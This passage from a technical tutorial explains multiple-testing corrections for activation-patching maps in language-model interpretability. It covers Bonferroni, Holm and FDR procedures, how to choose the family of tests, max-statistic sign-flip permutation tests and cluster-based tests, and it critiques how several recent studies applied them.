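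The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works in the same way but first divides 0.05 by $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1{122}$, which is about 5.39. This controls the FDR however the cells depend on one another. Only three cells pass, fewer than with Bonferroni, even though Bonferroni controls the stricter error rate. The Benjamini–Yekutieli thresholds are more lenient than Bonferroni's only from the sixth rank on, so the procedure makes little sense for a map on which the researcher expects only a handful of significant cells.

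### Correlated cells

The p-values of neighbouring cells tend to be correlated. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any correlation, because the probability of at least one false positive is never greater than the sum of the cells' separate false-positive probabilities. However, both methods lose power when cells are correlated. If all the cells at each position were identical, the map would contain only 11 distinct tests, one for each position from 5 to 15, and a threshold of 0.05/11, or 0.0045, would be enough. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00041 would then hold the FWER at 0.0045 instead of 0.05. Real maps fall between identical and independent cells, and the max-statistic permutation test recovers some of the lost power by measuring the dependence between cells.

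Correlation between cells affects whether the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that the procedure controls the FDR under positive regression dependency. Roughly, this condition requires that a low p-value in a cell with no effect never makes low p-values elsewhere less likely. Fithian and Lei (2020), in *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence*, explain that one-sided tests of jointly normal statistics meet the condition if no two statistics are negatively correlated, while two-sided tests fail it if any two are correlated.

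Patching maps probably meet neither condition. Researchers often use two-sided tests, since a patch can also push the output away from the clean answer. Negative correlations are also plausible, because in some prompt pairs the information about the name may move to the final token a block earlier than usual, which would raise the effect at position 15 in that block and lower it at position 5.

If the condition fails, the proof no longer applies, but the FDR may still be under control. Fithian and Lei note that researchers commonly use the procedure anyway, partly because many believe it is conservative under the kinds of dependence that arise in practice. Its FDR on 122 cells is at most 0.05 × 5.39, or 0.27, even in the worst case. *False Discovery Rate Control Under General Dependence By Symmetrized Data Aggregation* (2020) lists several proofs that the procedure is valid under weak dependence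 in the limit of many tests. But Fithian and Lei caution that such results hold only as the number of rejections grows without bound, which is far from the case for a map with eight significant cells at two sites.

Correlated false positives tend to cluster, so on maps with no real effects, an FDR of 5% could mean that one map in 20 has a whole column of false positives and the other 19 have none. A single real site can also loosen the threshold for the rest of the map. If it spans 11 blocks, it contributes 11 low p-values, and an unrelated cell then counts as significant with a p-value as high as 12 × 0.00041, or 0.0049.

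### Choosing the family

The corrections depend on the number of tests, which the researcher has to supply. A workable rule is to count every test that could have produced the claim. If the claim is that some cell between the two names and the answer carries information, and any of the 99 middle cells could have supported it, the count is at least 99. Splitting each of the 122 cells into its 12 attention heads gives 1,464 tests and lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.000034.

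*Foundation-model-guided radiogenomic discovery linking cancer genomes to cancer scans* (2026) applies this rule in another field. The study tested 2,984 combinations of gene measurements and image features in one group of patients and listed the best combination for each of 65 genes. It calculated q-values from all 2,984 tests. Correcting for only the 65 listed combinations would have made the smallest q-value about 46 times too small. Someone who reports the best layer for each position of a patching map faces the same choice.

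A researcher using several metrics can name one in advance as primary and correct over its map alone. If any of four metrics could have supplied the headline result, the family includes all four maps, for a total of 488 tests. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which measures how similarly different models represent the same data, takes an intermediate course by applying Benjamini–Hochberg separately for each similarity measure and setting. This supports claims about each measure separately, but doesn't correct for picking the most striking result across all the measures. Similarly, if a researcher holds the FWER at 0.05 on each of four maps, the chance of at least one false positive across them can be as high as 20%.

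The family of tests should also match the models a claim covers. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) corrects its layer-by-layer comparisons across the layers of each model, which suits claims about each model separately. For a claim that at least one of six models has a certain property, the family should span all six. Patching in both directions gives two maps, and the family should include all 244 tests if an effect in either direction would count. A claim that requires an effect in both directions needs a different calculation.

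Enlarging the family of tests affects Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg differently. If the researcher adds a second metric whose p-values are almost identical to those of the first, Bonferroni's threshold halves, but Benjamini–Hochberg marks nearly the same cells because the number of low p-values doubles along with the number of tests. Adding 122 cells with no effects instead would make both procedures stricter.

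These choices are partly a matter of judgement, so researchers should at least report them. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) does this well. It gives the number of comparisons in each family (18, 24, 12 or 6, depending on the figure) and lists the untested differences. By contrast, Rios-Sialer and colleagues apply no correction across layers.

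### Testing only the bright cells

A researcher who picks out a few bright cells by looking at the map should correct for every cell in the map, because picking them involves comparing all the cells. A common shortcut is to correct only for the cells picked. Suppose a researcher picks the five cells with the largest $t$ values from a map of 122 and tests them on the same 20 pairs, with a threshold of 0.05/5 = 0.01. If none of the 122 cells has an effect and the cells are independent, at least one of the five will pass in 71% of experiments.

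Choosing the five cells on one set of prompt pairs and testing them on a fresh, held-out set avoids this problem. The fresh pairs had no part in the choice, so 0.01 is then the right threshold. Testing five cells on 20 fresh pairs takes 100 patched runs, compared with 2,440 for all 122 cells. With 20 fresh pairs, a cell needs a $t$ of 2.86, well below the 4.3 that Bonferroni requires for the whole map. Splitting the original 20 pairs in half loses this advantage over testing the full map, because a cell needs a $t$ of 3.25 with 10 pairs and its expected $t$ is about 30% smaller.

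The held-out set has to consist of new sampling units, so testing a claim about many kinds of sentences requires new templates, not just new names in the old ones.

Alternatively, the researcher can choose one cell and record the choice before running any patches, and then use the ordinary 0.05 threshold. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio-language models handle tone of voice, comes close to this. Its main patch for Phi-4 is at the answer position in layer 25, where a separate read-out of the intermediate layers peaked on a task of telling questions from statements. A control patch at layer 1 had almost no effect. Choosing the layer with another measurement avoids selecting directly on the patching results, but the choice is fully independent of those results only if the two measurements use different prompts. Otherwise, a few unusual prompts could raise both measurements.

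### What three studies corrected

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asks whether models use the same attention heads to agree with a user's false statement as they do to judge or tell falsehoods. Pandey tested a shared set of heads in six models with three interventions: replacing the heads' outputs with their average, removing a direction from the residual stream, and activation patching. Of the 18 combinations of model and method, 14 remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

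The correction made no difference here. The published q-values imply that the same 14 results would have passed at an uncorrected 0.05, since the weakest of them has a p-value of about 0.018 and the strongest of the rest about 0.35. Holm's correction would have kept 12, dropping the activation-patching results in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-8B. Patching lowered the logit difference in those two models but raised it in Llama-3.3-70B, so the count of 14 combines effects in opposite directions. Pandey describes the significance marks in the main figure as corrected in the caption but as separate tests in an appendix.

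Each intervention in the 18 combinations covers a whole set of heads, so the combinations don't form a patching map. Pandey also patched heads one at a time in three models, but used the results to rank heads and compare the top 15 for each task, without testing individual heads. The corrected family excludes the tests of overlap between rankings and 13 confidence intervals for the ratio of output restored by shared heads to output restored by other heads. All 13 intervals exclude a ratio of 1, and the closest runs from 1.2 to 8.4. A rough reconstruction on a logarithmic scale suggests that Bonferroni would have rejected 11 of the 13 null hypotheses and Holm all 13, so leaving these intervals uncorrected probably did no harm.

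Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, tested 10 candidate connections, or edges, between places in the residual stream of GPT-2 small. They used 10 prompt pairs, and all 10 edges passed Benjamini–Hochberg. Every test in a family passes this correction if the largest p-value is below 0.05, so here it was no stricter than an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. Whether that is strict enough depends largely on how they chose the ten edges. They call them screened candidates but do not state how they screened them, or whether they did so on the same prompts. If they picked the strongest ten of the network's 7,140 possible edges, the correction should cover all 7,140, and for only those ten to pass, the largest of their p-values would have to be below 0.00007.

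In a separate experiment in the same paper, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri handled selection properly by ranking edges on 50 prompt pairs per condition and testing them on 50 others. For 50 edges in each of four groups, they tested whether patching the start of the edge changed the activation at its end, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| How they chose the 50 edges | Mean influence | Edges that passed |
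|---|---|---|
| Highest correlation between patch effects | 0.373 | 50 |
| Highest partial correlation | 0.305 | 45 |
| At random | 0.122 | 29 |
| Low correlation | 0.102 | 33 |

More than half of the random edges passed, so, as with Mazaheri's attention heads, a significant difference from zero is not enough to distinguish one edge from the others. The difference in mean influence is better evidence for the ranking. The selected edges had no advantage on a second measure, which concerns the model's output. Their means were 0.018 and 0.053, compared with 0.073 and 0.112 for the random and low-correlation groups, with wide variation. The results table gives corrected counts only for the influence measure. The paper reports no tests for its actual patching maps, which have up to 132 cells averaged over 8 prompt pairs.

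*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) studies ablation, which removes information from an activation instead of patching it in. Jiang removed the direction used by a probe, a simple classifier that reads a variable from the activations, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random directions. The eight main tests cover two tasks, two models and two kinds of control. After Holm's correction, all their p-values are at most 0.02.

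That figure is probably as low as the design allowed. The smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or 0.002, with 500 random directions and 0.005 with the 200 controls matched for variance. If four tests reached each minimum, Holm's procedure would give 8 × 0.002 = 0.016 for the first four and 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 for the others. For a patching map of 122 cells, 500 random controls per cell would be far too few. No cell could pass Bonferroni or Holm, and Benjamini–Hochberg could mark cells only if at least five reached the minimum. A researcher would need at least 2,439 controls per cell for a single cell to pass.

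Jiang's sweeps over every layer of three larger models are outside the family of eight. For these, Jiang counts a layer's peak as meaningful if the loss is at least three times the average for random directions. This rule ignores variation between training runs. Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model, passes on a task of tracking whether a binary string contains an odd number of ones, with a loss 60 times that of the random directions. But the loss averages 3.6 points over four training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4, so the t statistic is only 1.1. On a bracket-counting task, the same model's peak loss is 30.2 points with a standard deviation of 19.0. The p-value is about 0.05 before correcting for picking the largest of 12 layers.

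## The max-statistic permutation test

Bonferroni's threshold is stricter than necessary on a patching map because false alarms in neighbouring cells tend to coincide. A max-statistic permutation test accounts for this overlap when setting the threshold. The researcher repeatedly scrambles the effects so that no cell has a consistent one, and records the largest statistic from each scrambled map. A cell on the original map is significant if at most 5% of these maxima are at least as large as its own statistic. This controls the FWER at 0.05 because a map contains a false alarm exactly when the largest statistic among its null cells (those with no true effect) passes the threshold.

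Permutation tests go back to Fisher. According to *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, he showed that a researcher can compare two means without assuming that the data are normal, by shuffling the observations and counting how often the difference exceeds the original one. Westfall and Young developed the version for many simultaneous tests in *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing* (1993). Holmes and colleagues introduced the approach to brain imaging in 1996, and Nichols and Holmes wrote a practical guide to it, *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002). Brain images pose the same problem as patching maps, since researchers test thousands of small volumes at once and neighbouring volumes are correlated.

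### The procedure

The researcher starts from a table of effects with one row for each sampling unit and one column for each cell.

1. Compute the statistic in every cell, for example the absolute value of $t(c)$.
2. Draw a random sign, +1 or −1, for each sampling unit.
3. Multiply that unit's effects by its sign in every cell of the map.
4. Recompute the statistic in every cell and keep only the largest absolute value, $M_b$.
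5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for a total of $B$ maxima.
6. Compare each cell's original statistic with the $B$ maxima.

The adjusted p-value of a cell is

$$\tilde p(c) = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge |t(c)|\}}{B + 1}$$

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, use the same formula to identify which of several time series changed at a given moment. The added one counts the original map, which is the sign pattern with all signs positive. If no cell has an effect, the original map is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ maps, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. Without the added one, a p-value could be exactly zero, which can't be justified from a finite number of permutations.

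The maxima also provide a single threshold for the whole map. According to *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling*, a brain-imaging paper, the threshold at the 0.05 level is the 501st largest of 10,000 maxima, including the one from the original map. Every cell above the threshold is significant.

Sign flipping makes sense because, if a patch has no average effect and its effects vary symmetrically around zero, an effect of 0.8 logits on one prompt pair could just as easily have been −0.8. Brain researchers also use this method. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* describes a test of whether a group shows activation, in which the researcher reverses the sign for randomly chosen individuals. For a patching map, the procedure takes little compute, since the researcher can flip the running example's 20 × 122 effects 10,000 times without running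 the model again.

To test which effects exceed a smallest effect of interest $\delta$, the researcher subtracts $\delta$ from every effect before flipping signs and keeps the largest signed statistic instead of the largest absolute value.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher patches 4 prompt pairs and measures effects in three cells of a map, A = (4, 3, 5, 4), B = (2, 2, −1, 1) and C = (1, −1, 1, −1). Each cell's statistic is the absolute value of the sum of its effects, which is 16 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. Four pairs allow 16 sign assignments, but reversing all four signs doesn't change an absolute sum, so only 8 need checking.

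| Signs | A | B | C | Largest of all three | Largest of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 16 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| + + + − | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| + + − + | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| + + − − | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| + − + + | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| + − + − | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| + − − + | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| + − − − | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The list includes every pattern, including the original, so the formula doesn't need an added 1. Only one of the 8 maxima is at least 16, so A's adjusted p-value is 1/8, or 0.125. Tested on its own, B has a p-value of 3/8, or 0.375, because its sum is at least 4 in three rows. After correction, its p-value is 7/8, or 0.875, because the largest of the three cells' sums is at least 4 in seven of the 8 rows.

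Much of that increase comes from A, whose effects are so large that its sum stays large under many sign patterns and raises the maxima B is compared against. The step-down version of the test avoids this problem. The researcher tests the strongest cell against the maxima over all cells, the second strongest against the maxima over all cells except the strongest, and so on. If a cell's p-value is lower than that of a stronger cell, the researcher raises it to match. B is tested against the maxima in the last column, four of which are at least 4, so its p-value is 0.5. At the 0.05 level, the researcher would have stopped at A, because A fails and no weaker cell can pass after a stronger one has failed.

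On a real map, one cell with a large effect can keep smaller, consistent effects from passing. Suppose the clean and corrupted runs differ by about 6 logits. The cell at position 15 after block 12 always restores the clean answer, so its effect is about 6 in every pair. If the signs of 20 such effects are flipped at random, their mean has a standard deviation of about $6/\sqrt{20}$, or 1.3 logits, and exceeds 2.6 logits in either direction about 5% of the time. In the single-step version with raw means, that cell alone would stop any cell with a mean effect below 2.6 logits from passing, however consistent the effect. The step-down version marks the obvious cells first and then lowers the threshold for the rest.

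Corradini, Wright and colleagues (2026) explain in *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* why the step-down version still controls the FWER. It marks the same cells as closed testing, in which a researcher marks a cell only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every group of cells that contains it. On a map of 122 cells, each cell belongs to $2^{121}$ groups, far too many to test. But adding weaker cells to a group leaves its maximum on the original map unchanged and can only raise its maxima on the flipped maps. Among the groups in which a given cell is the strongest, the hardest to reject is therefore the one containing all the weaker cells, so it is enough to test 122 such groups, one for each cell.

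### Why all cells share the same signs

In step 3, a prompt pair gets the same sign in every cell. This keeps the correlations between cells intact. For two cells $c$ and $c'$ and signs $s_i$,

$$\sum_i s_i d_i(c)\, s_i d_i(c') = \sum_i d_i(c)\, d_i(c')$$

because $s_i^2 = 1$. If two neighbouring cells rise and fall together across the original prompt pairs, they also do so on every flipped map. When chance makes one of them large, the other is usually large as well, and together they produce one high maximum instead of two separate chances of one. If the researcher drew new signs for each cell, the cells would become independent, and the threshold would rise to about Bonferroni's.

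If the cells at each position were identical and the 11 positions were independent, the max-statistic threshold for 20 pairs would be a $t$ of about 3.2, compared with 4.3 for Bonferroni. The threshold for a real residual-stream map should fall between the two, and closer to 3.2 the more slowly the effects change from block to block.

With few tests, the gain can be negligible. Peng and colleagues simulated ten time series, three of which changed, and aimed for an FWER of 0.10. For normal data with equal correlation between the series, the max-statistic test had an FWER of 0.076 and Holm's procedure 0.072. The results were similarly close for heavy-tailed data and other patterns of correlation.

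### Assumptions

Flipping each unit's sign separately requires the units to be independent. If the sampling unit is the template, the researcher has to flip all pairs from the same template together, since flipping them one by one would be pseudoreplication.

The test also requires the effects to be symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, which is a stronger condition than having a mean of zero. Suppose that a patch changes the logit difference by −1 in 90% of prompt pairs and by +9 in the other 10%. Its true mean effect is zero, but in 12% of experiments with 20 pairs, every effect is −1. The $t$ statistic is then infinite, and the cell gets the smallest possible p-value. This cell alone would cause a false alarm in at least 12% of experiments.

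Testing differences from a control patch largely avoids the problem. If the real and control donors are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, swapping them reverses the sign of the difference $e_i(c)$ without making it any more or less likely. The symmetry then follows from the experiment's design, so the researcher doesn't have to assume anything about the distribution's shape.

For the whole map, the symmetry has to hold jointly, meaning that reversing the signs of all the null cells in a prompt pair must give an equally likely set of effects. Corradini and colleagues make the corresponding point for comparisons between two groups, where each outcome must have the same distribution in both groups and the outcomes must also be related to one another in the same way. On a patching map, joint symmetry would fail if positive effects tended to occur in two cells at once while negative effects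 occurred in one cell at a time.

Strong control, which a researcher needs to identify particular cells as having effects, also depends on subset pivotality, meaning that the joint distribution of the statistics in the null cells is the same whether or not other cells have real effects. Peng and colleagues satisfy this condition by computing each series' statistic from that series alone, and a $t$ statistic computed from one cell's effects also satisfies it. Dividing a map by its largest value would violate it, because a strong effect in one cell would then change the statistics in all the others. When the joint condition is in doubt, Peng and colleagues recommend Holm's procedure, which needs only a valid p-value for each test.

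### Raw effects and studentised effects

A researcher can use raw sums, as in the worked example, or $t$ statistics, which are studentised, meaning divided by an estimate of their own standard error. For a single cell the choice makes no difference to a sign-flip test. If

$$r(c) = \frac{\sum_i d_i(c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i d_i(c)^2}}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad t(c) = \frac{r(c)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{n - r(c)^2}}$$

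so $t$ always rises with $r$. Flipping signs leaves the squares in the denominator of $r$ unchanged, and a cell's flipped sums therefore have the same order as its flipped $t$ values. The choice matters only when the researcher compares cells to find the largest.

Effects often vary more in some layers than in others. Suppose a late-layer cell has a mean effect of 0.6 logits with a standard deviation of 1.2, and an early-layer cell has a mean of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 20 pairs, the standard deviation of the flipped means is about 0.29 for the late cell and about 0.03 for the early cell. If each cell is typical of its layer, nearly all the raw maxima come from late layers, so the early cell cannot pass, even though its $t$ of 4.47 is twice that of the late cell.

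The raw version still controls the FWER, but almost all of its false alarms and discoveries will be in the layers with the largest variance. Studentised statistics give layers a more equal chance of being flagged, so they are the better default for a map that covers many layers.

Studentising has a drawback when there are few units. In the worked example, it lowers B's adjusted p-value from 0.875 to 0.5 but raises A's from 0.125 to 0.25. A's rises because flipping the second and fourth pairs turns C's effects from (1, −1, 1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1), which have no variance, so C's $t$ becomes infinite and exceeds A's original $t$. Adding a constant to the standard error in every cell limits how large such accidental statistics can become.

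A different kind of standardising can ruin the test. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied how small chat models answer open-ended questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, each ideally corresponding to one concept. In Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, they looked for features that were more active in 1,633 answers full of philosophical vocabulary than in 1,994 answers to practical requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe.

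They randomly reassigned the answers to the two groups 200 times, and each time recorded the largest difference in mean activation over about 32,000 features. These maxima averaged 1.43, with 95% of them between 0.60 and 3.34. The largest difference with the real labels was 31.55, and no permutation came near it. But when they divided the differences by their standard deviation across features, the largest score was higher with random labels than with the real ones.

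The reason is that they recomputed this standard deviation for every permutation. Random labels shrink all the differences, leaving mostly noise, but the standard deviation shrinks equally, so dividing by it enlarges them again. The resulting score measures how far the top feature stands out from the others on the same map, whatever the size of the effects. The same problem arises when a researcher rescales every flipped patching map to its own maximum, or counts how many standard deviations a cell lies from the mean over cells, as Zhang and Nanda did with attention heads. A studentised statistic instead divides each feature's difference by its own standard error across samples.

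Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen rightly used the raw differences, but their permutations probably make the null maxima too small. They had 100 answers to each of 20 open-ended and 20 practical prompts, and answers to the same prompt resemble one another. They shuffled individual answers, which breaks up these groups, whereas shuffling whole prompts would preserve them. The finding may well survive anyway, because the real maximum was 22 times the average null maximum. The test also covers only the choice of features. Later in the study, they steered the model by adding features to its activations at various strengths, and they compared those conditions using confidence intervals instead of a null distribution of maxima.

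### The smallest attainable p-value

With $n$ sampling units there are $2^n$ sign patterns, and in a two-sided test the original pattern and its complete reversal always give the same absolute values. The smallest possible p-value is therefore

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

which is 0.0625 for 5 units, 0.031 for 6 and about 0.0005 for 12. With 5 templates, no cell can reach 0.05, even if the patch restores the clean answer perfectly every time. A one-sided test, in a direction chosen beforehand, halves these values. *BrainWave*, a toolbox for analysing magnetic recordings of brain activity, takes the reversal into account by running 2,048 permutations for 12 subjects, half of the 4,096 sign patterns. Its documentation warns of limitations with groups of fewer than 8.

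The smallest possible adjusted p-value doesn't depend on the number of cells in the map, which is an important advantage over Bonferroni. With 12 units and 122 cells, Bonferroni would multiply the smallest possible sign-flip p-value of 0.0005 by 122, giving 0.06, so no cell could pass at 0.05. A max-statistic test on the same data can still yield an adjusted p-value of 0.0005. If sign patterns are drawn at random, the max-statistic test needs at least 19 to reach 0.05 and Bonferroni needs 2,439, though a researcher should use thousands to get a stable p-value. The standard error of an estimate near 0.05 is about 0.007 with 999 random patterns and about 0.002 with 9,999.

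Six units are enough in principle but rarely in practice. A null cell's $t$ tends to be very large on the flipped map where all six of its effects have the same sign. With 6 units there are only 32 distinct sign patterns, so for a map of 122 independent null cells, about 98% of the flipped maps would contain at least one such cell. To stand out, a real effect would have to be much more consistent across units than those null cells. With 12 units, the share of flipped maps containing such a cell falls to about 6%.

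Scores with few possible values create a further problem. If the researcher records only whether a patch changed the model's answer, many flipped maps will have the same maximum. The test counts all ties against the cell, which makes it stricter than it needs to be. Corradini and colleagues propose breaking these ties with the second-largest statistic. If the two largest statistics on the original map are 6 and 5, a flipped map with 6 and 3 no longer counts as equally extreme. They prove that this refinement keeps strong control of the FWER and marks every cell that the ordinary step-down test marks. For a map of 122 cells, it takes 7,503 group tests instead of 122, which is still easy for a computer.

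Their simulations compared rare yes-or-no outcomes in two groups of participants. With 100 participants and 1,000 outcomes, a tenth of which had real effects, the refinement raised the average power from 32.8% to 57.1%. Breaking the ties at random gave 44.7%, but it can lead two researchers with identical data to different conclusions. With 10 outcomes, the refinement brought no measurable gain. The proof also covers sign flips, but the gain on a patching map would depend on how often the maxima tie.

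### A study of demographic identity

*Readable, Faithful, Used*, by Robbani, applies the max-statistic test to activation patching. Robbani tested whether the language model Mistral-7B uses a respondent's demographic identity when it predicts answers to opinion surveys. Each prompt describes a respondent by two attributes, such as race and political ideology, and asks a multiple-choice question from a Pew Research Center survey. At the tokens that state the identity, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 attention heads in one layer with those from a prompt about a different group, called the donor group. The effect is how much closer the model's predicted answers move to the donor group's real survey answers.

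Robbani repeated the patch in each of the model's 32 layers for six combinations of attributes. Each combination had 240 items, made up of 12 pairs of donor and recipient groups with 20 questions per pair. As a control, Robbani also patched one randomly chosen layer for each item. The test statistic is the $t$ of the difference between a layer's effect and the control's. Subtracting the same control from all 32 layers makes their effects correlated, and using the same signs across layers preserves that correlation. The test is one-sided and takes the maximum over the 32 layers.

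The first analysis treats the 240 items as independent and uses 2,000 random sign patterns. But the 20 questions for each pair share the same two groups, so Robbani treats this analysis as descriptive. The main analysis averages the effects within each pair and uses all 4,096 sign patterns of the 12 averages. The table compares the results with a test of layer 11 alone.

| Attributes | Strongest layer, 240 items | Adjusted p | Strongest layer, 12 pairs | Adjusted p | Layer 11 alone, 12 pairs |
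|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 11 | 0.0005 | 11 | 0.066 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 1 | 0.0005 | 8 | 0.122 | 0.27 |
| Age and party | 15 | 0.015 | 14 | 0.266 | 0.022 |
| Religion and party | 8 | 0.036 | 8 | 0.210 | 0.15 |
| Education and income | 9 | 0.14 | 15 | 0.822 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 14 | 0.18 | 4 | 0.524 | 0.11 |

The strongest layer passes the test for four of the six combinations when the analysis uses 240 items, but for none when it uses 12 pairs. For race and ideology, the strongest layer is the same in both analyses, but its p-value rises from 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 random patterns, to 0.066.

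Layer 11 has a much smaller p-value for race and ideology when Robbani tests it alone, because that test needs no correction for a search over 32 layers. Robbani had singled out the layer beforehand, in a separate analysis that read information from the model without patching. The result also passes a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests, covering layers 1 and 11 in all six combinations. It is good evidence of a real effect, although Robbani first noticed the relevant attention head by looking through lists of top-ranked heads. Effects across the study are small, ranging from 0.001 to 0.012 on a scale where the model's predictions typically differ from the survey answers by about 0.37.

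Here the max-statistic test had no advantage over Bonferroni. Layer 11's uncorrected p-value of 0.0020 corresponds to 8 of the 4,096 sign patterns, and multiplying it by 32 layers gives 0.063, slightly less than the max-statistic test's 0.066. This can happen because the max-statistic test compares $t$ values across layers. With only 12 pairs, some layers reach a given $t$ by chance more often than others, and these layers raise the maxima with which layer 11 is compared. Bonferroni uses layer 11's own p-value, which already reflects how rarely that layer reaches such a high $t$ by chance.

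Robbani also compares the layers that had the largest average effects to those that passed in the 240-item analysis. For religion and party, layers 11 and 12 had the largest effects, but layer 8 passed. For race and religion, layers 7 and 10 had effects of 0.0030 and 0.0026 and failed, while layer 1 passed with a steadier effect of 0.0010. Education and income gave the largest effect in the study, but no layer passed. Robbani concludes that using average effects alone would have produced three wrong localisations.

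It would be more accurate to call them unsupported. A layer can have a real effect and still fail a test, particularly with so few independent pairs. The layers that passed in their place are no better established, because they passed only when the test treated all 240 items as independent. When the test uses the 12 pairs as its units, neither layer 8 nor layer 1 passes, and the strongest layer for race and religion is layer 8 rather than layer 1.

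When Robbani patched a single attention head in layer 11 for race and religion, the predictions moved away from the donor group's real answers, relative to a control, in all 12 pairs. The published one-sided p-value is 1/4,096, the smallest possible with 12 pairs, and the two-sided value is 2/4,096. A second run found the effect again, with a two-sided p-value of 0.005.

### From layers to a full grid

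In Robbani's patching tests, the family is the 32 layers, because the patches are always at the identity tokens. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* likewise patches one layer at a time, in three models. Published max-statistic tests on a full grid of layers and positions are hard to find, but the procedure is the same. The researcher takes the maximum over every cell that can have an effect, and over both maps if the study patches in both directions.

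Robbani tested a full grid of 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of 32 layers, but by reading from the model instead of patching it. For each head, Robbani correlated the distances between demographic groups in the head's output with the distances between the groups' real survey answers, then shuffled the group labels 2,000 times and recorded the highest correlation among the 1,024 heads each time. Depending on the attributes, this highest correlation averaged between 0.21 and 0.32 with shuffled labels, and its 95th percentile was between 0.34 and 0.46. The best of 1,024 heads therefore reaches a correlation of about 0.3 by chance, though the same value might look respectable for a head chosen in advance. The highest correlations with the real labels passed this test for all six combinations, with p-values of 0.0155 or less.

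A test based on the maximum is good at finding a few strong cells but poor at finding many weak ones. It could easily miss an effect that Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe in their study of how a model represents preferences about time. The attention step of layer 18 did not stand out when they patched it at the final position, but it became a major contributor when they patched it at all 34 positions at once, over 160 prompt pairs. They suggest that layer 18 makes small contributions at several positions, each too weak to notice on its own. A researcher who expects such an effect can patch whole layers, as they did, and take the maximum over layers.

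## Clusters of cells, peak layers and onset layers

A moderate effect that runs through several neighbouring blocks can fail the max-statistic test in every one of them. Suppose that in the running example the cells at position 12 ("gave") have $t$ values of 2.5, 2.9, 3.1, 2.8 and 2.4 in blocks 5 to 9. The max-statistic threshold for this map is between 3.2 and 4.3, so none of them passes. Yet five such values in a row look less like chance than five scattered over the map. A cluster-based permutation test accounts for this by testing groups of neighbouring cells.

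### Scoring clusters

*Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data* (Maris and Oostenveld, 2007) set out the version that became standard in brain research. Its example is a magnetic recording of one person's brain activity while they listened to sentences with sensible endings and sentences with absurd ones, such as "The climbers finally reached the top of the tulip." Maris and Oostenveld compared the responses to the two kinds of sentence at 600 time points from one sensor and grouped neighbouring time points where the responses differed in the same direction.

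For a patching map, the steps are:

1. Compute $t(c)$ in every cell.
2. Keep the cells whose $|t|$ exceeds a cluster-forming threshold, such as 2.09 for 20 pairs.
3. Join adjacent kept cells into clusters, with positive and negative cells kept apart.
4. Add up the $t$ values in each cluster to get its mass.
5. Flip the signs of whole prompt pairs, as in the max-statistic test, repeat steps 1 to 4, and record the largest absolute mass on the flipped map.
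6. Mark a cluster as significant if at most 5% of these maxima are at least as large as its own mass.

The cluster at "gave" has five cells and a mass of 13.7. Whether that mass is enough depends on how long the runs of cells above 2.09 are on the flipped maps. Suppose clusters can only form within a column, meaning the cells at one position. If all 122 cells were independent, chance would rarely lift more than two neighbours above 2.09 together, and a cluster would need a mass of about 5, so this one would pass easily. If all the cells in a column were identical, every false alarm would fill its whole column, and a cluster would need a mass of about 35, so this one would fall far short.

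Maris and Oostenveld point out that the cluster-forming threshold doesn't affect the false-alarm rate, because the researcher applies the same threshold to the permuted data. But it does change which effects the test can find. A high threshold misses weak effects that extend over many cells, while a low one favors long, weak runs over short, strong ones. The researcher has to fix the threshold before seeing the results.

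The choice of cluster score also affects which effects the test detects. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* scores each cluster by its number of time points instead of its mass, which makes the test sensitive to long, weak effects and insensitive to short, strong ones.

### Which cells are neighbours?

In a brain recording, neighbouring measurements are close together in time or on the scalp. A patching map has a natural order of this kind only along its layers, because neighbouring tokens need not be related. Information at "gave" need not pass through "the" and "bag" to reach the last token, since attention can carry it there in one step. In Nanda's map of GPT-2 small, no position between the changed name and the final token showed a notable effect.

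A sensible default is to join cells only within a column. Joining neighbouring positions makes sense when several tokens form one unit, such as the pieces of a long surname. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a block, so neighbouring head numbers give no reason to join cells. Any rule fixed in advance keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% on a map with no effects, but a poor rule reduces the power to detect real effects.

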